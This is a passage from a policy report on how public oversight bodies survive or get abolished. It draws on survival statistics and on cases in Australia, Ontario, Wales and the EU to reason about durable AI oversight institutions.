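Two researchers sorted the bodies by purpose, such as regulating, giving expert advice or representing users, and compared their risks. Regulators had half the risk of representative bodies, with a margin of error from about a third to three-quarters. The risk for expert bodies was roughly three-quarters that of representative bodies, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Executive bodies and departments without a minister had just over half the risk of advisory bodies. The sorting involved judgement, and the researchers initially agreed on about three-quarters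 of the cases and settled the rest by discussion.

| Comparison | Source | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not executive action | Lewis | About 0.5 |
| President from a different party than at creation | Lewis | About 1.7 |
| Regulator, not representative body | Greasley and Hanretty | 0.50 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, not advisory body | Greasley and Hanretty | 0.54 |
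| Government further from the founding government on the left-right scale | Greasley and Hanretty | 1.00 |

If the two British effects multiply, an executive regulator faced little more than a third of the risk that an advisory expert body faced. Many people draw nearly the opposite lesson from Israel and Hungary, where the most powerful bodies seemed to be in the most danger.

The two findings are compatible if a body's survival depends on whom its power constrains. A regulator of electricity or water mostly constrains companies. Investors want the rules to stay the same after the next election, so a government that closes the regulator loses their confidence. The Israeli commissioner constrained the legislators who could abolish his office, and nobody lost money when they did. An AI regulator with power over developers would be more like the electricity regulator. It would become more like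 the Israeli office if it also judged how ministers or the security services use AI, or if the developers it annoyed had close friends in government.

Greasley and Hanretty expected new governments to close bodies that their opponents had created, but found no evidence that they did. They suggest three reasons. British governments may not build their own preferences into new bodies. Each party may avoid closing the other's bodies because it expects the other to retaliate. Or public bodies may adapt to new ministers enough to make closing them pointless, which resembles what happened to the AI institutes in Washington and London.

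*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) examined British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies deliver services, such as driver licensing, and are closer to ministers than the bodies Greasley and Hanretty studied. The paper found that a change of politicians did affect whether agencies survived, with ministers trying to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created. This need not contradict Greasley and Hanretty, who measured how far apart two governments were on a left-right scale, because an ambitious minister may be just as willing to close an agency that a party colleague set up.

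Executive agencies also provide the most direct test of whether good work protects a body, because they have published performance targets. James and colleagues found that agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than those that met them. Replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat safer.

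This weakens the case for relying on a good record, though targets are a narrow measure of one. An agency can answer letters on time and still have no reputation with anyone influential. The result is also compatible with Carpenter and Lewis's theory, because missed targets are routine, unlike disasters. A body's worst mistake may affect its survival much more than its average performance does. Britain's first lottery regulator had this more serious kind of trouble. A parliamentary committee criticised its head, who resigned after a libel case in 1998, and a new Labour government soon announced that a commission would replace the regulator.

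Publicity can also endanger an agency. James and colleagues found that ministers' wish to make their mark had a stronger effect on agencies with heavy media coverage. MPSA's *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information* offers a possible reason: ministers who learn about an agency from the newspaper rather than from civil servants may decide its fate less systematically.

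### Formal safeguards and effective work

Formal rules may also help a body do its work well. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram used statistical comparison and case studies to examine national human rights institutions, which exist in well over a hundred countries and investigate how governments treat people. They found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and countries moving towards democracy. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support.

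Linos and Pegram measured effectiveness, not survival, and a more effective institution may face more attacks. But their result suggests a way that law could build support. If hospitals, employers or members of the public had a legal right to bring complaints about AI systems, an evaluator would have regular contact with people who have a reason to defend it. Handling those complaints would also take up staff time that a small technical team might prefer to spend on testing.

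### Which bodies get strong law

Statutory agencies were half as likely to end as other agencies, but the statute may not account for all of the difference. Governments choose which bodies to put into law, and they may choose ones that already have wide support and would last longer even without a statute.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all new bodies have broad support, and 20 per cent of those close within ten years. The other half have little support, and 60 per cent of those close in the same period. Legislators give a statute to 80 per cent of the well-supported bodies and to 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the statutes have no effect on closure. Then 28 per cent of the bodies with a statute close, compared with 52 per cent of those without one. A researcher who could not observe support would find that statutory bodies close about half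 as often, and might attribute the difference to the statutes.

Lewis's explanation for his result includes both legal protection and political support. Closing a statutory agency requires a vote of the legislature, and statutory agencies are also better placed to win support on the committees that oversee them and set their budgets. His model controls for party control, war, unemployment and whether an agency had its own budget line, but not for how popular an agency was when it began. Greasley and Hanretty face a similar difficulty, since a body's purpose also shapes its legal form.

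Selection can also make strong legal protection look less useful than it is. Founders who expect trouble have the most reason to entrench a body, so the bodies in greatest danger may get the strongest protection. This could explain why guardians have both the strongest legal basis and the worst survival record among institutions for future generations. Entrenchment may also attract attacks. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo protections set up by earlier governments.

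Better evidence would come from cases where neither a body's supporters nor its opponents decide how much legal protection it gets. The US Supreme Court created such a case in June 2026 when it ruled against removal protection, because the justices were ruling on a constitutional principle, not on each agency's popularity. Researchers could test whether the time members stay in office changed more after the ruling at agencies that lost protection than at those that never had it. For several years, though, the data would cover the ruling's effect under only one or two presidents.

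## Two cases where one government attacked several bodies at once

Court rulings that change the legal protection of many bodies at once are rare. It is more common for one government to attack several bodies within a few months. These cases are also useful to researchers, because the parties, the parliament and the economy are the same for every body. If one body survives and another closes, the reason, luck aside, is probably a difference in their legal basis, supporters or work.

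The method is limited because the bodies usually differ in several ways at once, and the government may want to end one of them more than the others.

Australia's government attacked three climate bodies starting in September 2013, and Ontario's attacked three legislative watchdogs in November 2018. One of the Australian bodies was not established by statute, so that case mainly tests whether legal basis matters. All three Ontario offices were established by statute but had very different supporters, so that case is more useful for judging the effect of support.

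### Australia's climate bodies

Julia Gillard's Labor government created the three Australian bodies in 2011 and 2012, when it also introduced a tax on carbon emissions. The Climate Commission explained climate science to the public, and its members met more than 20,000 Australians (Davis, 2013, *Climate Commission abolished by Abbott*). The Climate Change Authority advised the government on emissions targets. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation lent money to renewable energy and efficiency projects from a A$10 billion public fund. The corporation is a bank and doesn't oversee anyone, but it belongs in the comparison because the next government tried to abolish it in the same way as the Authority.

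Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the September 2013 election after promising to abolish the carbon tax. Ministers took office on 18 September, and the next morning the environment minister, Greg Hunt, telephoned Tim Flannery, head of the Climate Commission, and closed the commission. In Wilkinson (2020), *'You b*****ds sacked me.' When the climate sceptics arrived*, Flannery calls the closure "their very first act in government" and doubts that the cabinet had even met.

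Hunt began work on abolishing the Authority at the same time. According to Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission*, a minister could abolish the Commission whenever he liked, but only an act of parliament could close the Authority. The two bodies offer an unusually clean test of what a statute adds, because the same party had created both within about a year, both advised on climate change, and the same minister wanted to abolish both.

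Hunt said his department would take over the Commission's work and that closing it would save up to A$1.6 million a year. Within a week, Flannery and his colleagues had relaunched it as a charity, the Climate Council. It raised about A$1 million from the public in little more than a week, mostly in small donations, and it is still running. The donors saved the Commission's expertise and public work but could not give the charity official standing, although it also no longer had to worry about offending a minister.

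### The votes in the Senate

The government needed the approval of the Senate, the upper house, to close the other two bodies, and the Senate can reject bills outright. The table gives the votes on second reading, when senators decide whether to accept a bill in principle. The figures for the climate bodies come from the official record of debates, Hansard (2013) for December, Hansard (2014) for March and Hansard (2014) for June. Those for two health agencies, which the same government also wanted to abolish, come from a tally by the lobbying firm Hawker Britton (2017).

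| Date | Body to abolish | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2013 | Clean Energy Finance Corporation | 29 | 38 |
| 3 March 2014 | Climate Change Authority | 32 | 38 |
| 18 June 2014 | Clean Energy Finance Corporation (second bill) | 28 | 35 |
| 22 September 2014 | Health Workforce Australia | 31 | 29 |
| 25 November 2014 | National Preventive Health Agency | 33 | 34 |

The first three results are less impressive than they look. Most Australian senators serve six years, and those who win seats at an ordinary election take them the following July. Labor and the Greens therefore kept their Senate majority for more than nine months after Labor lost power, and they were voting to keep bodies they had created.

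The finance minister, Mathias Cormann, told the Senate in June that "the Australian people have already voted on this legislation". He also objected to borrowing money to run a bank that competed with private lenders. Labor's Kate Lundy had answered the first point in December, saying that parliament could repeal the tax and keep the bank.

The corporation also had friends outside Labor and the Greens. Nick Xenophon, an independent who had not voted for the carbon tax, thought it reckless to close the corporation before the government had explained its own climate policy. John Madigan of the small Democratic Labor Party liked what it did for farmers and manufacturers. Pyburne and Chowns (2013), in *Clean Energy Finance Corporation (Abolition) Bill 2013*, a briefing from the parliamentary library, quote energy companies and investors who wanted to keep it. They also give the government's own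 estimates, in which closing the corporation improved one measure of the budget by A$706 million over four years but worsened the cash balance by A$83 million. (Neither figure counts the interest the government would save by borrowing less.)

The harder test came when the new senators took their seats on 1 July 2014. The government held 33 of 76 seats and needed 39 votes. According to The Guardian's *Double dissolution trigger provided by Senate rejection of bill to abolish CEFC* (2014), it had to win over six of the eight senators outside the coalition, Labor and the Greens. Three of the eight belonged to mining tycoon Clive Palmer's party, so he could block any bill that Labor and the Greens opposed.

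In late June, with the former American vice-president Al Gore beside him, Palmer announced that his senators would help repeal the carbon tax but would keep the Authority and the corporation, which settled the matter. The Senate repealed the tax on 17 July. A week earlier, it had started debating a second bill to abolish the Authority, but it never voted on that bill. Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* records that the bill lapsed in April 2016.

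Because the Senate had twice rejected the bill to abolish the corporation, Abbott could also have called an election for every seat in both chambers. If the new Senate had rejected the bill again, the two chambers could have voted on it together. The Greens dared him to call the election, but he didn't. His successor, Malcolm Turnbull, called such an election in 2016 over other bills, a few months after deciding to keep the corporation.

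### Why one body shrank and the other grew

The Senate kept the Authority in existence but could not make the government fund it. The Authority's staff fell from more than thirty to about ten over the next few years. Several members left, and the government was slow to replace them. The chair, Bernie Fraser, resigned in September 2015, and Hunt then appointed a new chair and several new members.

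This did not happen to the corporation because its statute, unlike the Authority's, gave it money every year until 2017 without a fresh vote in parliament and ordered it to invest that money. When Hunt told the corporation to stop lending, it carried on. It cited its "positive duty" to invest in *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (CEFC, 2014), published on the day of the second Senate vote. By then its portfolio had grown from A$536 million to about A$700 million in ten months. Ministers could not cut off its funding, but they could still influence what it invested in, and in 2015 they tried to steer it away from wind farms and rooftop solar panels.

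A Senate vote protected the preventive health agency even less. Senators refused by one vote to abolish it in November 2014, but the government had already moved its work into the health department in the middle of that year, so little more than the agency's name survived.

The Authority recovered after Labor returned to power in May 2022. The Climate Change Act passed that year gave it a formal role in advising on national targets and yearly progress, and it received more money and hired again. The American Office of Technology Assessment, whose founding act is also still in force, never reopened. The most obvious difference is that the Authority had never fully closed. It still had members, a few staff and recent reports, so the new government could expand it without starting again.

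### Ontario's three watchdogs

Ontario's legislature has only one chamber. Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won 76 of its 124 seats in June 2018. On 15 November his finance minister, Vic Fedeli, announced the end of three independent offices in a single short paragraph of an economic statement:

- the Environmental Commissioner, who reported on the province's environmental record and helped people use their environmental rights
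- the Child Advocate, who spoke up for children in state care and other vulnerable young people
- the French Language Services Commissioner, who checked whether the government served French speakers properly

All three were officers of the legislature, which appointed them, and they did not answer to ministers. Each had a basis in statute. Bill 57, the Restoring Trust, Transparency and Accountability Act, cut the number of such officers in the province from nine to six. The public had one day of hearings, on 3 December, which the union CUPE complained about in *New Conservative Bill set to damage Ontario's democracy*. The bill passed on 6 December, three weeks after Fedeli introduced it.

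Fedeli said the closures would save money, cut red tape and make the province more competitive. Critics noticed that the Environmental Commissioner, Dianne Saxe, had published a damning report only days earlier, as National Observer's *Ontario environment watchdogs say Doug Ford just gutted law protects your rights* (2019) describes. The report probably didn't cause the closures, because a bill that amends dozens of laws takes longer than a few days to draft, and the report gave the government no reason to close the other two offices.

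The bill gave most of the work to two older watchdogs. The Auditor General would choose one of her own employees as Commissioner of the Environment and direct that person's work. The environment minister would take over teaching the public about environmental rights. The Canadian Environmental Law Association's *Province proposes to abolish Ontario's environmental watchdog* pointed out that citizens usually use those rights against ministers.

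The Ombudsman took over investigating complaints about child welfare and French-language services. Children lost more than French speakers did, because the Advocate's job had been to take the child's side, and an ombudsman has to be impartial between the complainant and the institution.

Under the Auditor General, environmental criticism remained sharp. In December 2019 she reported that the government's climate plan did not rest on sound evidence. In August 2023 she found that the process for opening protected land around Toronto to housing had favoured certain developers. The housing minister resigned and Ford reversed the policy. Saxe's small office would have struggled to achieve those results. But the Auditor General decides how much attention the environment gets, and a later one may give it less.

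### What the francophone protests won

The economic statement also cancelled a planned French-language university in Toronto. Ontario has roughly 600,000 French speakers, with their own schools and newspapers. Their umbrella organisation, the Assemblée de la francophonie de l'Ontario, began to organise opposition at once.

Ford made concessions on 23 November, eight days after the announcement. He promised to amend the bill so that the Ombudsman's office would include a French Language Services Commissioner. He also promised a full ministry for francophone affairs and an adviser on the subject in his own office. He did not restore the independent commissioner or the university.

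The largest protests came after the concessions. Amanda Simard, a francophone member of Ford's party, left its caucus on 29 November, and on 1 December about 14,000 people, by the organisers' count, marched in some forty towns. The bill passed five days later and still moved the commissioner's office into the Ombudsman's. The early anger and the risk of more therefore seem to have produced the concessions, and the marches seem to have added little for the commissioner. They may have helped the university, which the province revived in 2019 when the federal government offered to share the cost.

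The protesters' gains are easy to overrate. Ontario Out of Doors' *Environmental Commissioner*, an article on the original bill, shows that the government had planned from the start to keep an environment commissioner by moving the role into the Auditor General's office. French speakers had to protest to get roughly the same arrangement that environmental groups received without asking. The new ministry was a real gain for French speakers, but a ministry is part of the government and can't oversee it. The Ombudsman's new commissioner started work about eight months after the old office closed.

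### Comparing the results

| Body | Statute | Who outside the government could stop abolition | The organisation | The work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Commission | No | Nobody | Closed in a day | Continued by a charity |
| Climate Change Authority | Yes | Senate | Survived | Cut back, then expanded from 2022 |
| Clean Energy Finance Corporation | Yes | Senate | Survived | Continued and grew |
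| Environmental Commissioner | Yes | Nobody | Ended in 2019 | Mostly moved to the Auditor General |
| Child Advocate | Yes | Nobody | Ended in 2019 | Investigations moved to the Ombudsman; much of the advocacy lost |
| French Language Services Commissioner | Yes | Nobody | Ended in 2019 | Moved to a commissioner under the Ombudsman |

In these six cases, a statute protected a body only where a second chamber could refuse to repeal it. This fits the assumption behind legal entrenchment that is most likely to fail, which is that someone with a vote will oppose repeal. In Ontario, nobody whose vote the government needed had a reason to oppose repeal.

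The statutes did have a smaller effect in Ontario. They required Ford's government to publish a bill, which gave francophones three weeks to seek amendments, and their main gain for the commissioner was one such amendment. Supporters of Australia's Climate Commission learned of its closure only after it had happened, so all they could do was build something new.

A second chamber that the government does not control can protect a body, but it does not guarantee survival either. Health Workforce Australia had a statute and faced the same Senate as the climate bodies, but senators voted to abolish it by a margin of two. Palmer's party and Xenophon supported that bill, then two months later opposed the bill to abolish the preventive health agency. In July 2014 the Senate voted 32 to 30 to ask the government not to close the National Water Commission, but parliament abolished the commission the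 following year.

Public support preserved a body's functions more often than the body itself. Donors kept the Climate Commission's work going without its official status, and francophones kept a designated commissioner who was no longer independent. The corporation might be an exception, since its borrowers and investors spoke up for it and it survived, but Labor and the Greens would have voted to keep it anyway.

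The kind of support also mattered. Francophones were organised, lived in many of Ontario's towns and had at least one sympathetic legislator in the governing party. The children whom the Advocate represented could not vote, and many had nobody to organise for them. Adults objected on their behalf at the hearing, but the government made no comparable concession. That is discouraging for bodies that represent people not yet born.

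### Other explanations

**Palmer may have saved the climate bodies to use them in bargaining.** In October 2014 the government needed votes for its own climate policy, which paid companies to reduce emissions. Palmer's senators supported it, and it passed by 31 votes to 29. In return, the government agreed that the Authority would study emissions trading, a policy Abbott had spent years attacking. If so, the Authority survived because Palmer found it useful, and a different party holding the balance of power might have agreed to abolish it in exchange for something else.

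That is probably right about Palmer, but the statute still mattered. The government could close the Climate Commission without anyone's vote, so nobody could have bargained over it. The explanation does weaken the evidence, because Palmer announced his position on both surviving climate bodies at once. From July 2014 their survival was effectively one decision and should not count as two successes for statutes.

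Another possibility is that the corporation survived because it made money and had business partners. This would explain why senators from outside the left supported it, and perhaps why Turnbull kept it. It can't explain why the Authority survived, because the Authority earned nothing and mostly told governments to cut emissions faster.

**French has a special standing in Canada.** The constitution protects French-language schools in provinces where most people speak English, and a 1986 Ontario law guarantees government services in French in many areas. In 2001 Ontario's highest court stopped an earlier Conservative government from cutting services at Montfort, a French-language hospital in Ottawa, partly because of an unwritten constitutional principle that protects minorities. These protections gave Ford's lawyers reason to be careful. Ford also faced pressure from national politics, because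 a federal election was due in 2019 and every federal party wanted votes in Quebec.

The constitution did not save the independent office, though, and its influence is hard to separate from that of the people who invoked it. The campaign to save the Montfort had filled an arena in Ottawa with protesters in 1997, four years before the court ruled. Many of the same organisations were still active in 2018, and they had experience, lawyers and a famous victory behind them. The legal standing of French had helped to create the constituency that defended it, and a new oversight body can't count on such a constituency in its first years.

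## Wales: a statute with public consultation behind it

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is the usual example of an office that won public backing before it opened. The Welsh government consulted thousands of people while preparing the law, and the office has operated without a break since 2016. But Labour, the party that created the office, governed Wales until May 2026, when the office first faced a government of another party.

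### From a closed commission to a new law

Welsh ministers had helped fund the UK Sustainable Development Commission, but they could not save it when the UK government withdrew its funding. They decided that Wales needed its own statutory body, and Labour promised one before the 2011 Welsh election. In the meantime, Peter Davies, who had represented Wales on the old commission, advised ministers as Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, a post with no statutory basis.

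The new law began as a sustainability bill. According to Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who examined the bill at the time, recalled that the term "future generations" replaced "sustainability" because nobody could define sustainability. He thought the new term might be just as vague.

In 2014 Davies led a national conversation called The Wales We Want. Volunteers held more than 100 discussions about what people wanted to leave to their children and grandchildren. Nearly 7,000 people took part, or about one resident in 440. Participation was voluntary, so the conversation probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Labour had promised the law three years earlier, so participants could influence its goals much more than the decision to have a commissioner.

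### What the Act requires

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives duties to 55 public bodies, according to Minnis (2026) in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament). They include the Welsh ministers, the councils, the health boards and the National Library. The number fell by one in March 2026, when the government took a digital agency back in-house.

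Each public body must set objectives, explain how they contribute to seven national goals, and report on its progress every year. The goals are a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and language. Public bodies must also consider the long term, try to prevent problems and involve the people their decisions affect. Because ministers can defend almost any policy as serving one of the seven goals, the Act was easy to support but is hard to enforce.

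Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023. The commissioner is a corporation sole, so the office can own property and make contracts regardless of who holds it. The office is also legally separate from the Crown. The commissioner is only weakly protected against dismissal, because ministers judge whether the grounds for dismissal are met.

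The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, an investigation into how well one or more public bodies take account of the long-term effects of their work. The bodies must hand over the information the commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it. The commissioner then publishes a report with recommendations.

Jones and colleagues list those recommendations as binding. Walker, however, said that public bodies must respond to them but are "not required to deliver". Walker was giving evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first decade.

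Under section 22 of the Act, a public body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation from a section 20 review unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or decides to deal with the matter in another way. It must publish its response and give reasons if it doesn't follow the recommendation. A body would break the law if it ignored a recommendation, but probably not if it published weak reasons for rejecting it.

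This duty to follow or explain, which Rose counts as a hard power, covers only part of what the commissioner produces:

| What the commissioner issues | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Recommendations from a section 20 review | The body takes all reasonable steps to follow them, or explains why not |
| Recommendations to ministers on the national goals or indicators | The commissioner publishes them; ministers have no duty to follow them |
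| Advice on a local well-being plan | The local board publishes the advice with its plan |
| Future Generations report, once per Senedd term | Ministers present it to the Senedd; nobody has a duty to follow it |
| Speeches, letters and press statements | Nothing |

The commissioner cannot delay a decision, fine anyone or order a public body to act, and has no clear power to take one to court. Citizens have no enforceable rights under the Act. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible for it, called this an "intentional policy choice". Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau Navarro, sorts Welsh commissioners into regulators, champions and promoters, and puts her own office among the promoters, the weakest type.

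The office has about 30 staff. Ministers set its budget, which has peaked at about £1.8 million a year. In 2025 the economist Calvin Jones put the budget at £1.6 million, in a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

Money also limits the section 20 power. Howe used it only twice in seven years, to examine how public bodies buy goods and services and how the Welsh Government applies the Act. She told the committee that reviews were expensive, but that the threat of one sometimes got results. Her office used to save up for reviews until a change in accounting rules stopped it from holding reserves, which the committee called unacceptable. Reviews have continued despite this, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) is a web page for a third, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy").

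### The M4 relief road

The best-known evidence of the Act's influence is a motorway that Wales did not build. The M4 is the main road into south Wales, and traffic often backs up around Newport. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) traces plans for a relief road back to the early 1990s. By 2017 the Labour government favoured a new motorway south of the city, across the Gwent Levels wetlands.

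Howe gave evidence to the public inquiry in February 2017. In a later letter, she wrote that she was addressing the meaning of the Act, regardless of anyone's view of the road. In public she was less neutral. After the decision, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) recalled her objection that the road was a "short-term, 20th century solution".

The inquiry's inspector backed the road anyway, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it on 4 June 2019. BBC (2019) reported that the cabinet had decided in April that Wales could not afford the £1.4 billion scheme, and that Drakeford also cited "substantial adverse impacts" on the Gwent Levels.

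The case for crediting the commissioner with this is weak. A road that the government cannot afford will not go ahead, whatever the commissioner thinks of it. Welsh ministers have to consider the Act in such decisions, so a reference to it in a decision letter doesn't show that it changed the result. The inspector also had Howe's evidence on the Act, and he reached the opposite conclusion. Drakeford didn't adopt her reading of the law. About two weeks later, *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that Howe was arranging a meeting with officials about "fundamental differences" over what the Act meant.

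The Act may still have made it easier to refuse the road on environmental grounds, and Howe's evidence gave opponents the support of a public official. The government later froze new road schemes and dropped most of them, which fits her argument better than one decision about an expensive motorway does. According to the committee, several witnesses, including Howe, said it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision.

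The dispute over the road is better evidence of the office's independence. For two years Howe publicly opposed a flagship project of the government that had appointed her and paid for her office, and she kept her job and her budget.

Smaller changes are easier to trace to the office. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all of Wales's public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local services, are now working on climate risk assessments. Only half were doing so before Walker's 2025 report. This is the office's own account of its success, but others could check it.

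### What the Senedd committee found

The committee collected evidence from May to December 2025 and published its review in March 2026. Its members were three from Labour and one each from Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalist party), the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. The committee concluded that the Act was still needed but that progress had been slow and uneven. The Auditor General told it that some public bodies gave the Act little or no explicit thought. Wales Environment Link, an alliance of environmental charities, cited an estimate that half of the Welsh Government's spending harms the climate and nature.

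Few members of the public know about the Act. Most of the nearly 350 citizens the committee consulted knew little about it, though they liked its aims once somebody explained them. Jane Davidson, the former minister who helped to initiate the Act, said that "many, many, many people" in Wales still didn't know it existed. In contrast, nearly 80 per cent of the stakeholders who answered the commissioner's own survey said they had at least a fairly good understanding of it. The Building Communities Trust reported a similar divide in the voluntary sector, where national charities are among the Act's biggest supporters but most local community groups have hardly heard of it.

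Any sense of ownership the 2014 conversation created evidently didn't spread far or last long. The committee wanted the next government to hold another conversation by the end of 2029.

Witnesses disagreed most about enforcement. Critics complained that the Act has too little enforcement power. Several health bodies and councils replied that more enforcement would turn the commissioner from a helpful adviser into an inspector, and two academics warned that Israel's powerful commissioner had lasted only one term. The committee recommended a compromise in which the commissioner could start legal challenges but would still mostly advise and encourage.

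It also recommended that the Senedd, not ministers, should appoint and fund the commissioner. This would probably help, because Wales now elects the whole Senedd by proportional representation, so a single party will seldom have a majority. But the Senedd could still leave the post empty, as Israel's parliament did, unless the law also set an enforceable deadline.

### The election of May 2026

The Welsh Conservatives went into the Senedd election promising to abolish the commissioner's "post and office", which *Fix Wales* (2026) listed as wasteful spending. Closing the office would save about one pound in every 19,000 that the Welsh public sector spends, so money is unlikely to be the whole reason. The party also wanted to build the M4 relief road and restart every frozen road project, and an official whose job is to object would be an obstacle to those plans. The pledge did not mention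 repealing the Act.

Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, was the bigger electoral threat. A week before the vote, *The Senedd Manifestos* (Groves, 2026) reported that polls showed it had a chance of leading the next government. None of its five core pledges concerned the commissioner, but it planned to scrap Wales's net-zero targets and break up Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator, according to *Climate experts say Reform UK manifesto threatens Wales' clean energy progress* (Jones, 2026). A party with those plans would have had little reason to keep a commissioner who regularly raised climate issues.

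Plaid Cymru won the most seats and formed the government, ending 27 years of Labour rule. One of its members had sat on the committee that wanted to strengthen the Act, and the party had not been hostile to the office. The office still existed after its founders lost power, but the parties most likely to close it were in opposition.

Walker has behaved as if the office will continue. Within days of the election, *Senedd for Future Generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) offered members ideas for giving long-term issues more weight in their work. Walker also asked the new government to give a fresh response to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November. He set that deadline himself, because the recommendations came from his Future Generations report rather than a section 20 review.

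### Two disputes with the new government in office

The M4 became an issue again within five months, when ministers were about to make a major announcement about the motorway in early October 2026. *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that Walker urged them not to "take Wales backwards", pointing to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires. It would have been safer to comment after the announcement, but he spoke before it, when he could still influence it and ministers had the most reason to be annoyed.

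In November he called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models, until Wales had national guidance and safeguards (*Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026)). Data centres can use a lot of electricity and water. They also bring investment, and the UK government had chosen parts of Wales as "AI growth zones" the year before. Developers and ministers in London badly wanted the projects that Walker was asking to pause.

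Environmental charities also wanted a pause, though. Friends of the Earth's petition *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026) was already collecting signatures in October. In December, Shipton (2026) reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that CPRW, the Welsh countryside charity, had backed Walker's call. Environmental charities are also among the groups most likely to defend his office if a government attacks it. The call therefore shows that he can disagree with powerful people, but it is weaker evidence that he would disagree with his own supporters. A harder test would be a wind farm or a line of pylons that is needed to cut emissions but that countryside campaigners strongly oppose.

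Neither statement created a legal duty to reply. If Walker wanted to create that duty for data centres, he could open a section 20 review of how several councils and the Welsh Government weigh the centres' long-term effects. The review would take money and many months, and developers could win more approvals while he worked.

### Why the office has lasted

The simplest explanation for the office's survival is that nobody with the power to close it has wanted to. Unlike the UK Sustainable Development Commission, the office has so far survived a change of government, but the new ministers have not said they want to close it. No hostile party has yet governed Wales, so the record doesn't show how the office would fare under one.

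The statute has probably helped protect the office in less dramatic ways. It gave Walker a term that ran past the election, so the new ministers inherited a commissioner they had not chosen. It also put duties on dozens of organisations, many of which have written the Act into their plans and hired people who understand it. Abolishing the office would require a bill, and because the Senedd is elected proportionally, the government would usually need another party's votes to pass it. However, ministers could halve the office's budget without amending the Act.

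The Act also gives a government an excuse to merge the commissioner's office with the Auditor General's. The Auditor General examines the same public bodies under the same law, and witnesses told the committee that the two roles overlap. The two offices have dealt with this by agreement, but a government that wanted to close the commissioner's office could say, as Ontario's did, that the auditor would carry on the work.

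Public ownership is the weakest explanation for the office's survival. A 2014 consultation with 7,000 people cannot explain why the office still exists in 2026 if most citizens don't know about the law that came out of it. The office does have organised supporters among national charities, public servants and researchers. *Progress, challenges and unleashing transformative potential*, a report by the IWA, a Welsh think tank, calls the Act the best piece of legislation the Senedd has created. It is unknown whether these supporters could change enough votes to deter an attack on the office, because they have never had to try.

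The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review*, Howe's 2022 review of the Welsh Government, concluded that the Act's success owed more to leadership and commitment than to established processes. Many of those leaders belonged to the government that lost power in 2026. If their successors care less, the office could lose influence without anyone passing a law or cutting its budget.

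The next danger with a known date comes in February 2030, when Walker's term ends about three months before the next Senedd election. If ministers appoint a successor on time, that person will serve until 2037, whoever wins. If they are late, the post will be empty when the next government takes office, and section 17 of the Act sets no deadline for filling it.

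## Statutes and bills for AI oversight, tested against the ways bodies end

A statute can create an AI oversight body and still leave its leadership, funding and timetable to the government of the day. The European Union has had an AI law since 2024 and has already postponed part of it. Canada's AI bill lapsed before becoming law. Members of the US Congress have proposed four bills that would give an AI body a statutory basis, but none had passed by early December 2026.

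### The EU kept the office and postponed the duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which came into force that August, refers to the office but gives the legal powers to the Commission. The Commission could therefore merge or rename the office, or replace its director, without outside approval, but it could not abolish the powers, because only the EU's legislators can amend the Act.

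Those powers are much stronger than those of the institutes in London and Washington. They apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office that does this work had more than 125 staff in 2025.

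Another part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Companies selling stand-alone systems of this kind originally had to meet rules on testing, record-keeping and human supervision from August 2026. An amending regulation delayed this by 16 months, to December 2027.

The delay had practical reasons. Europe's technical standards were unfinished, and several governments had not named the national authorities that would enforce the rules. But technology companies had also lobbied hard for more time. Because of the delay, someone whom a badly tested system wrongly rejects for a job in early 2027 will not have these protections.

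Postponement most resembles never setting a body up, because a rule that has not started brings in no complaints or fines and wins no supporters. But it does not quite fit any of the six ways of ending or weakening a body, since nobody lost a post or a budget. The AI Office lost little, because national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. In its proposal for the amendment, the Commission even sought new powers for the office over products that a company builds on its own AI model.

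Strict legal requirements didn't prevent the delay. The Commission had to propose it, and a majority in the European Parliament had to agree, as did at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Such requirements can stop one hostile government, but here most MEPs and governments wanted more time.

### Canada's commissioner who never existed

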